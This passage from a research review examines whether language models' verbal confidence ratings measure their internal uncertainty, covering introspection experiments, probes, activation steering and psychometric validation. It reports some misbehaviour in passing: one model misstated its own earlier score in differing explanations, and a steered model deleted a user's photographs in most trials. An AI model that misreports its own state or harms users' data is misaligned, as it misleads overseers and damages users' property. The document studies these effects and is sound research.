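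The relation was stronger when Ackerman replaced correctness in the earlier test with the entropy of the model's answer probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, the partial correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Entropy is arguably the fairer measure of access, because a model can use its uncertainty well even if that uncertainty poorly predicts whether its answers are right. Here, the probability of the top answer separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.5 to 0.75.

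In practice, the models gained little from this ability. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team more accurate than the better of the two members, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Models also followed misleading cues. For example, several delegated more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at these. Claude Opus 4.1 gave its own earlier score as 22%, 64% and 36% in different explanations of its decisions, though the prompt didn't contain the score.

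Ackerman also asked the models directly how confident they were of answering each question correctly. In most cases, their decisions in the game tracked the earlier entropy more closely than these ratings did, and tracked surface signs of difficulty less closely. Verbal confidence may therefore understate how well a model can use its uncertainty.

The game's main weakness as a test of privileged access is that it doesn't compare the model with an observer. The controls cover only the kinds of difficulty that Ackerman measured, and a model may have learned which questions are hard for language models in general. Controlling for the other models' results on the same questions, which Ackerman had already collected, would be stricter.

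A companion test, the Second Chance Game, comes closer to excluding public information. The model is told that its earlier answer was wrong and has to give a different one. It isn't shown the earlier answer, so it has to predict what it would have said. At best, models changed their answers about half as often as perfect self-prediction would require. For three OpenAI models, Ackerman could rule out random choice, a preference for implausible options and added noise as explanations for the changes. But knowing which answer one would give is a different ability from knowing how likely it is to be right, and models that did well in one game often did not do well in the other.

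### Four criteria for introspection

A model that predicts its own uncertainty better than an observer can has private information, but this result doesn't show how that information gets into the model's report. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposes four criteria for introspective awareness. Lindsey steers a model's activations towards a concept, such as text in capital letters, and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time when the steering used the right layer and strength.

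The criteria can be applied to a confidence rating, with mixed results.

| Criterion | What it requires of "I'm 90% sure" | Evidence for verbal confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The model is in fact in a state of high certainty | Mixed, since ratings crowd at the top of the scale and often fit the model's behaviour badly |
| Grounding | The rating would change if that state changed | Good for Gemma 3 27B, whose ratings moved when Kumaran and colleagues swapped activations between questions |
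| Internality | The state affects the rating without passing through text the model has written | Good for the same ratings, doubtful after long reasoning |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents its own certainty before stating it | Indirect at best |

Accuracy here means that the rating matches the model's state, whether or not the answer is right.

It is hard to show that a model's confidence draws on internal information, because the model could be judging its written answer as any reader would. The swaps between questions avoid this problem because they left the text unchanged. With long reasoning, a reader can often see the doubt in the text, as when the outside reader nearly matched DeepSeek's confidence.

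The fourth criterion excludes reports that translate a state directly into words. Lindsey imagines stimulating a model's neurons so that it tends to say "love" and then asking what it is thinking about. The model may answer "love" without recognising anything about itself. Similarly, a model could turn evenly spread answer probabilities directly into a low confidence rating. In Gemma, the state behind the rating seems to be more than a summary of token probabilities.

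But even a rich evaluation of the answer may not meet the criterion. A model can rate its confidence that Jefferson was the third president by considering only Jefferson, without representing anything about itself. People often do the same. A confidence rating could therefore be useful, and could even draw on private information, without any metacognitive representation. Lindsey acknowledges that the experiments with injected concepts don't directly demonstrate such a representation either.

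### Self-monitoring or a sense that something is odd?

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the evidence for introspection is weaker than it looks. For a report to count as introspection, they require that the task need privileged access and that the report come from a second-order process, one that represents something about the model's other representations. Accurate reports can't establish the second condition, because a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size could detect interventions reliably without monitoring itself.

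They make the same point about *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to predict its own behaviour predicted it better than an equally informed outside model did. This finding meets the condition of privileged access, but the model could succeed by processing the situation as it normally would and reporting the result.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined two kinds of experiment. In one, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have computed from the models' own activations. Classifiers given only the embeddings of the input words did about as well or better. On one task with three possible labels, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time, while such a classifier was right 50% of the time. The models could therefore have solved these tasks from the text alone.

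The other experiment resembles Lindsey's but adds a condition that leaves the model's activations unchanged and instead tells it in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when "manipulated text" was one of the options, they failed to distinguish changes to the prompt from changes to their activations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may only be detecting that something is unusual.

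Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply that noticing an anomaly can be introspection. By Lindsey's criteria, a report counts as introspective if it depends on the internal change, doesn't pass through written text and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. They kept the text the same, injected a concept at one of ten positions or nowhere, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters located the injection in 44% to 66% of cases on average, where guessing among the positions would give 10%. With random vectors of the same length, the models did worse than chance, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result.

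The models' success at locating the disturbance answers part of the objection, because a vague sense that something is odd wouldn't reveal its position. But Zou and colleagues tested only concepts from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials, so the success rates are probably higher than they would be for concepts in general. Locating a disturbance also doesn't require a representation of one's own state in Singh and colleagues' sense. The two sides disagree partly about how strictly to define "introspection".

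The objection raises a practical problem for confidence ratings, whichever definition one prefers. A rating may fall because the model is unsure of its answer or because the prompt looks strange. Researchers could compare oddly worded questions that the model answers reliably with ordinary questions that it often gets wrong. If its confidence dropped only for the odd wording, the rating would be tracking the wording rather than the model's uncertainty about its answer.

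Evidence that models can access their own internal states tends to weaken when the text gives no clues about those states. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) told four models to repeat a fixed sentence and raise a score. They didn't explain that the score came from the models' activations. The models could shift their activations in the rewarded direction only slightly, and the effect varied between models and datasets. This experiment tests control over internal states rather than reports of them, but an earlier study had found more control when the text revealed the target.

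### A state that models don't report

A model may also fail to report a state that clearly affects it. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) added a direction associated with descriptions of pain to the activations of three open-weight models and asked them what had changed. As a control, Ferrara gave each model only the text it had written under steering. The smaller models identified the change hardly any better with the injection than from this text alone. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials.

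A probe could tell an injected pain state from an injected sadness state with 98% to 100% accuracy. The injected state also affected Qwen2.5-32B's choices. When it had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with the sadness direction. After some training, the smaller models reported the injected state correctly on every new task, so they could learn to use this information in their reports.

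An unchanged confidence rating therefore doesn't show that the model's underlying uncertainty is unchanged. But an injected pain state is artificial, while models have read many examples of people saying how sure they are. A failure to report injected pain is therefore only weak evidence of how often models fail to report uncertainty.

### How large is the advantage for uncertainty?

The best evidence that models have private information about their uncertainty comes from factual recall. Averaged over layers and datasets, the advantage is 0.01 to 0.03 AUROC on questions where models disagree, and almost zero on all questions together. The delegation game suggests that models can act on their uncertainty to some extent, with partial correlations of up to 0.3 for correctness and nearly 0.5 for entropy. These figures can't be combined, because the probes were compared with outside models but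 involved no self-report, while the game involved a decision by the model but no observer. Neither experiment tests whether a model's verbal confidence predicts correctness better than a matched observer does.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found a much larger advantage for a model's own activations on new topics than the small gaps between peers would suggest. This may be because their observer was a classifier that used question embeddings and was trained only on trivia. Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested their probes on the same datasets, and their observers included models that could answer the questions themselves. Such a model has its own signs of whether a fact is easy to recall, and these often apply to its peers too.

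Even direct access to a model's activations doesn't guarantee an advantage. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, had an AI agent predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Three tools that describe activations in words or features gave it no advantage over an agent that saw only the transcript. The study concerns the causes of behaviour rather than uncertainty, but it suggests that information in the activations may be hard to use, for the model as well as an observer.

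The studies conflict most clearly on reasoning. Ashuach and colleagues found an advantage for facts and none for mathematics, while Ackerman found no significant difference between factual and reasoning questions. The difference in tasks may explain this, because Ackerman's reasoning questions were graduate-level science problems, which also require much stored knowledge. Ackerman's models may also have delegated questions that are hard for every model, in ways that the controls missed. If a peer model's activations predicted the delegation decisions on the science questions as well as the model's own did, the apparent self-knowledge would be mostly knowledge of which questions are difficult.

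## How can one test whether a format measures uncertainty?

Each kind of experiment described so far leaves another explanation possible. For example, a stable rating may come from habit, and steering an internal state may change a report that doesn't normally depend on that state. Researchers can rule out more of these explanations by running the experiments on the same answers from the same model.

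In this hypothetical example, a library uses an open-weight model to answer factual questions. Its developers want each answer to have one of five labels: "almost certainly right", "probably right", "even odds", "probably wrong" or "almost certainly wrong". Do these labels measure the model's uncertainty?

### One set of answers, one earlier state

The model first answers 2,000 questions under a prompt that doesn't mention confidence. The developers grade the answers and then keep each question and answer fixed, as Kim and Kang did for token confidence. Every confidence request comes after the answer, so the software can compute the activations up to the post-answer position once and reuse them. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, did this with 11 open-weight models, which rated 189 clinical interviews under many prompts.

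The developers set the labels' numerical values in advance at 0.95, 0.75, 0.50, 0.25 and 0.05. The score is the sum of these values, each weighted by the probability the model gives to its label. If the model gives 60% to the first label, 30% to the second and 10% to the third, the score is 0.845. Ghosh and colleagues first scored each label by its observed accuracy, which was circular because the score then contained the correctness it was supposed to predict. They also had to exclude one model's labels because it used practically only two of the five, so the developers should check for this before going further.

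Next, they need a measure of uncertainty that doesn't come from the model's ratings. They sample ten more answers to each question and train a probe at the post-answer position to predict how many of the ten agree with the fixed answer. They train the probe on half of the questions and use the other half for all the tests below.

The probe depends on a prompt too. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Such a probe is the difference between the model's average activations on prompts that announce a test and on prompts that look like ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and built a probe from each of the 36 pairs. Two probes with the same wording but different test items were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings, the cosine was only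 0.37. The developers should therefore build their probe under several prompts and check that the results agree.

Tests that use probes also need a control probe trained on shuffled labels. When Noël shuffled the training labels for a published set of probes, the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, which came from the best layer in each model.

In the example, the probe correlates with the label score at 0.40, so it accounts for 16% of the variance in that score. Part of this could reflect difficulty that anyone can see. The developers therefore fit two baselines, one using the words of the question and answer, and one using the rating of another model of similar ability that reads both. Together, the baselines account for 9% of the variance. Adding the probe raises this to 19%, so the probe explains 10 percentage points that the baselines do not.

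### How much of a score belongs to the question?

The developers then elicit confidence in each answer in four formats:

- the five labels
- an integer from 0 to 20
- a free sentence, which a second model converts into a probability
- four wagers, in which the model may stand by its answer or pass

In each wager, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses c points. Answering gains points on average if the chance of being right is above c / (1 + c), which was two thirds in the earlier test, where c was 2. Penalties of 0.25, 1, 3 and 9 put the threshold at 20%, 50%, 75% and 90%. The score is the share of wagers the model accepts.

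Generalizability theory, a branch of psychological measurement, splits the variance of such scores by source. An item here is a question with its fixed answer:

score = overall average + item effect + format effect + item-by-format effect

The item effect is what all formats have in common about one answer. The format effect raises or lowers every score in one format equally, so it doesn't change how the answers rank. The item-by-format effect is whatever one format adds for one answer, including random error if the developers ask only once. With k formats, the share of the variance in the average score that belongs to the item is

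share = σ²(item) / (σ²(item) + σ²(item × format) / k)

Suppose the item variance is 0.02 and the item-by-format variance is 0.05. For a single format, the item share of the total is 0.02 / 0.07, or about 0.29. For the mean of four formats, it is 0.02 / 0.0325, or about 0.62, because averaging partly cancels the item-by-format effects. Reaching a share of 0.80 would take ten formats. Asking more questions would make the estimates of these shares more precise but wouldn't raise the shares.

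The expected correlation between two of the formats is also roughly 0.29. The three correlations that Ghosh and colleagues found between integers, labels and passes average only 0.10. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 36 formats like theirs, though this is a rough estimate from rank correlations.

Noël applied the method to probes used to compare four Qwen2.5 models. With one wording and one sample of test items, the share of the variance due to the model was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise this share only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. In Lin's study, stable differences between patients accounted for 10.5% of the variance in depression scores, and the choice of model accounted for 30.0%.

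If the library hides every answer that scores below 0.50, the format effect also matters, because a format that produces higher scores puts more answers above the cutoff. With a format variance of 0.03, the share drops to 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.20 for one format and 0.02 / 0.04 = 0.50 for four. Lin's results show how much this can matter. Two models separated people with and without depressive symptoms about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.80, but one would flag 24 people in 100 and the other 80.

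Averaging scores across formats makes sense only if the formats measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to measure the same thing and keep the same answer format. The library's four formats differ by design, so that comparing them can show what they share. Their mean is not necessarily a better confidence score, because the wagers may also reflect caution.

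A high share shows that the formats measure a stable quantity, but it doesn't show which one. Suppose half of the questions come from an easy set and half from a hard one, and the average scores of the two sets differ by 0.4. This adds 0.04 to the item variance, and the share for a single format rises from 0.29 to 0.06 / 0.11 = 0.55, even though no format distinguishes between answers within a set any better than before. The developers should therefore calculate the share separately for each set.

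Lin also found that consistency barely correlated with accuracy. The models' ratings of the questionnaire's eight symptoms had a median consistency with one another of 0.91, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But across all combinations of model and prompt, consistency had a correlation of only 0.02 with how well the ratings identified depression.

### Agreement that comes from the format

To find out which quantity a score reflects, researchers compare it with other measures. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, set out the classic way to do this. They look for agreement between different methods of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and check that measures of different traits do not agree too closely (discriminant validity). Every test combines a trait with a method, so two tests can correlate because they share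 either one. Distinguishing these two causes requires at least two traits and two methods.

Familiarity with the subject is the obvious second trait for the library, because a model may sound confident about anything famous. The developers also ask the model to rate its familiarity using five labels, and offer it wagers on whether it could answer another question about the same subject. The matrix contains the correlations between the four scores, with reliabilities in brackets. Each reliability here is the correlation between two wordings of the same measure.

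| | Confidence, labels | Familiarity, labels | Confidence, wagers | Familiarity, wagers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, labels | (0.90) | | | |
| Familiarity, labels | 0.75 | (0.88) | | |
| Confidence, wagers | 0.25 | 0.22 | (0.80) | |
| Familiarity, wagers | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 | (0.82) |

The two label scores, one for confidence and one for familiarity, have high reliabilities and a correlation of 0.75. But confidence measured with labels has a correlation of only 0.25 with confidence measured with wagers, so the label scores agree mostly because they share a format. A model would produce this pattern if, for instance, it tended to choose the top of any list of labels for some questions. Someone who saw only the label scores might instead conclude that confidence depends heavily on familiarity.

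Campbell and Fiske give four criteria. First, correlations between different measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero, and the values here, 0.25 and 0.28, barely meet this. Second, these correlations should be higher than those between scores that share neither trait nor method, and they are only slightly higher than the 0.22 and 0.24 found here. Third, they should be higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method, but they are far lower. Fourth, the traits should be related in the same pattern under every method, and checking this requires at least three traits.

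Campbell and Fiske discuss an old example of this problem from a study of laboratory animals. Hunger and thirst had a correlation of 0.87 when the experimenter measured both with an activity wheel, which is about as high as the wheel's reliability. The correlation between the wheel and a different apparatus was 0.48 for hunger and 0.33 for thirst.

*Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) used the matrix to check personality questionnaires that language models filled in. It required the correlation between two measures of the same trait to exceed the comparable correlations between different traits by more than 0.40 on average. For the library's confidence labels, the difference is 0.02.

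Low correlations can also result from unreliable measures or from scores that hardly vary, as when integer scores cluster near the top of the scale. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends using several indicators for each combination of trait and method, so that a statistical model can remove measurement error. A simpler correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For a correlation of 0.25 and reliabilities of 0.90 and 0.80, this gives 0.25 / √(0.90 × 0.80) = 0.29, so unreliability explains little of the poor agreement.

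### Changing the state, then the format

Correlations can't show that the labels depend on the internal state, so the developers now steer the model at the post-answer position, along the direction they found from sampling agreement. They hold the question, the answer and the label request constant, and keep the change small, at one standard deviation of the natural variation along that direction.

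The size of the steering effect matters as well as its sign. Across questions, a probe score one standard deviation higher is associated with a label score 0.11 higher. Steering by the same amount raises the label score by 0.05. The state appears to influence the label, but about half of the association across questions may come from something else, such as information at other positions or a cause that affects both the state and the label.

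Suppose steering raised the reported score by 0.11, but the reported score hardly rose when the probe score was naturally higher. The developers would have found a way to control the report, but they wouldn't have shown that it measures the state in ordinary use, because steering may also activate a neighbouring direction that is normally inactive. If the two scores were strongly correlated without steering, but steering had no effect, they might have a common cause. It might also be that the model uses a copy of the same information from elsewhere, as Gemma apparently can when it detects errors.

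Swapping activations between questions, as Kumaran and colleagues did, is a useful second test because it uses states that the model produced itself.

The developers then change the format slightly without changing the state, for example by listing the labels in reverse order. Such changes can have large effects. In Lin's study, some prompts offered the letters A to D as answers. When A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", the share of people the models flagged changed by a median of 21 percentage points, and by up to 85. Even when every version had to select the same number of people, reversing the letters changed the decision for a median of 21% of them.

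Reversing the list lowers the average score for the library's model by 0.06, which is easy to correct. Scores from the two orders correlate at 0.80, compared with 0.90 for rewording alone, so the order also changes how the answers rank.

The developers should repeat the steering with the reversed list. If steering favours whichever label comes first, it will now lower the confidence score. If it still raises the score, the effect follows the meaning of the labels rather than their position.

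### Control states and a later decision

Steering along the uncertainty direction could change any rating, and steering along other directions could change the confidence labels, as happened with the mood ratings that Martorell and Bianchi studied. The developers therefore find a second direction for familiarity and steer along each in turn. They also steer along random directions of the same length, which has almost no effect.

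| Steering direction | Change in confidence labels | Change in familiarity labels |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty (towards more agreement) | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Familiarity (towards more familiar) | +0.04 | +0.06 |
| Random, same length | +0.00 | +0.00 |

The uncertainty direction is fairly specific, but the confidence labels aren't, because familiarity moves them almost as much as uncertainty does.

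Control states are informative only if they differ enough from uncertainty. Lin compared the models' depression ratings with questionnaires on depression and on post-traumatic stress. The ratings tracked the depression questionnaire significantly better than the other one in only 4% of model-prompt combinations. But scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.84, so the data could not show whether the models confused the conditions. The library needs questions that separate familiarity from uncertainty, such as one about an obscure detail about Einstein and one about which continent the Zambian town of Kaoma is on.

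The last test is whether the labels predict what the model does. In new copies of each conversation, without the confidence request, the model has to give its answer to a user or say that it doesn't know. Because the rating and the decision come from separate copies, neither can influence the other. The label score predicts the decision with an AUROC of 0.62 and the probe with 0.70, so the labels miss something related to the decision.

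*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) made a similar comparison for personality by correlating the average questionnaire scores of 25 models with ratings of 2,500 of their responses. The library has to compare individual answers, because a model that is cautious on average may still withhold answers it should give.

A decision to answer also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The developers can tell the model that wrong answers will cause serious harm, then ask for both its decision and its label. If the model withholds more answers but chooses the same labels, the labels don't measure caution. If the labels drop too, they probably reflect how ready the model is to commit to an answer. Marsh and colleagues stress that the line between trait and method is often unclear, and whether this is a flaw depends on what the labels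 are for. A library that only wants fewer wrong answers might welcome a label that includes some caution.

### From results to conclusions

The table lists patterns that the tests can produce, assuming developers calculate the results within question sets of similar difficulty.

| Pattern of results | Permitted conclusion | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay the same under rewording, with no link to the probe or to decisions | The format gives a stable score | Which quantity it measures, if any |
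| Scores follow the probe, but the baselines predict them equally well | The scores contain information about difficulty | Whether any of it is specific to the model |
| Scores follow the probe beyond the baselines but don't move under steering or swaps | The scores and the internal variable share information | Whether they have a common cause, or the model reads a copy elsewhere |
| Scores move under steering but don't follow natural variation | The direction can control the report | Whether the report uses this variable in ordinary use |
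| Scores follow natural variation and move under steering and swaps, but control states move them as much | An earlier state influences the report | Whether that state is uncertainty or something broader |
| The same, but control states have little effect, and decisions don't follow the scores | The format measures an internal variable related to uncertainty | Whether the model acts on other information or weighs risks differently |
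| The same, and decisions follow the scores too | The format measures this variable for this model and kind of question | Whether the variable tracks the truth, for example with common misconceptions |
| The earlier state is the same, but small changes of format reorder the scores | Part of the score belongs to the format | How large that part is across other formats |

The library's labels fit the fifth row and the last one. They respond to a state that exists before the request, but familiarity affects them almost as much, and the order of the list changes the ranking. The developers could use the labels to sort answers roughly if they check how accurate each label is, but they couldn't call the labels a measure of the model's uncertainty. One remedy would be to change the request to ask about the answer rather than the subject, then repeat the tests on new questions.

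### What is possible with closed models

Many of the most capable models are available only through a provider's interface, which returns text and sometimes token probabilities. Researchers can still give such a model a fixed answer and elicit confidence in several formats. They can calculate variance shares, fill in a multitrait–multimethod matrix, and compare the ratings with surface features, another model's ratings, and later decisions. If the interface doesn't return probabilities, they can estimate the label scores by asking the same question repeatedly. Kim and Kang note that they did not test closed models.

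Outsiders, however, have less control over the conditions. A provider may add hidden instructions, withhold the model's reasoning, or update the model during the study. Technical changes can also affect the results. When Lin ran a compressed version of the same 7-billion-parameter model with different software, a median of 21% of the decisions about patients changed. Researchers should therefore record the exact model version and repeat some early measurements at the end.

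Researchers without access to a closed model's activations can't read them before asking for a rating, steer them or swap them between questions. They can change the model's uncertainty only through text, for example by adding a passage that contains the answer. If the rating rises, the model may have retrieved an evaluation it had already made, or it may have read the passage again when asked for the rating. Behaviour alone can't distinguish these explanations. A closed model can therefore fail the tests of stability, discriminant validity and agreement with decisions, but passing them doesn't show that its ratings depend on an earlier internal state. Results from open-weight models make such a state plausible in closed ones, but only someone with access to the activations, such as the provider, can test for it directly.
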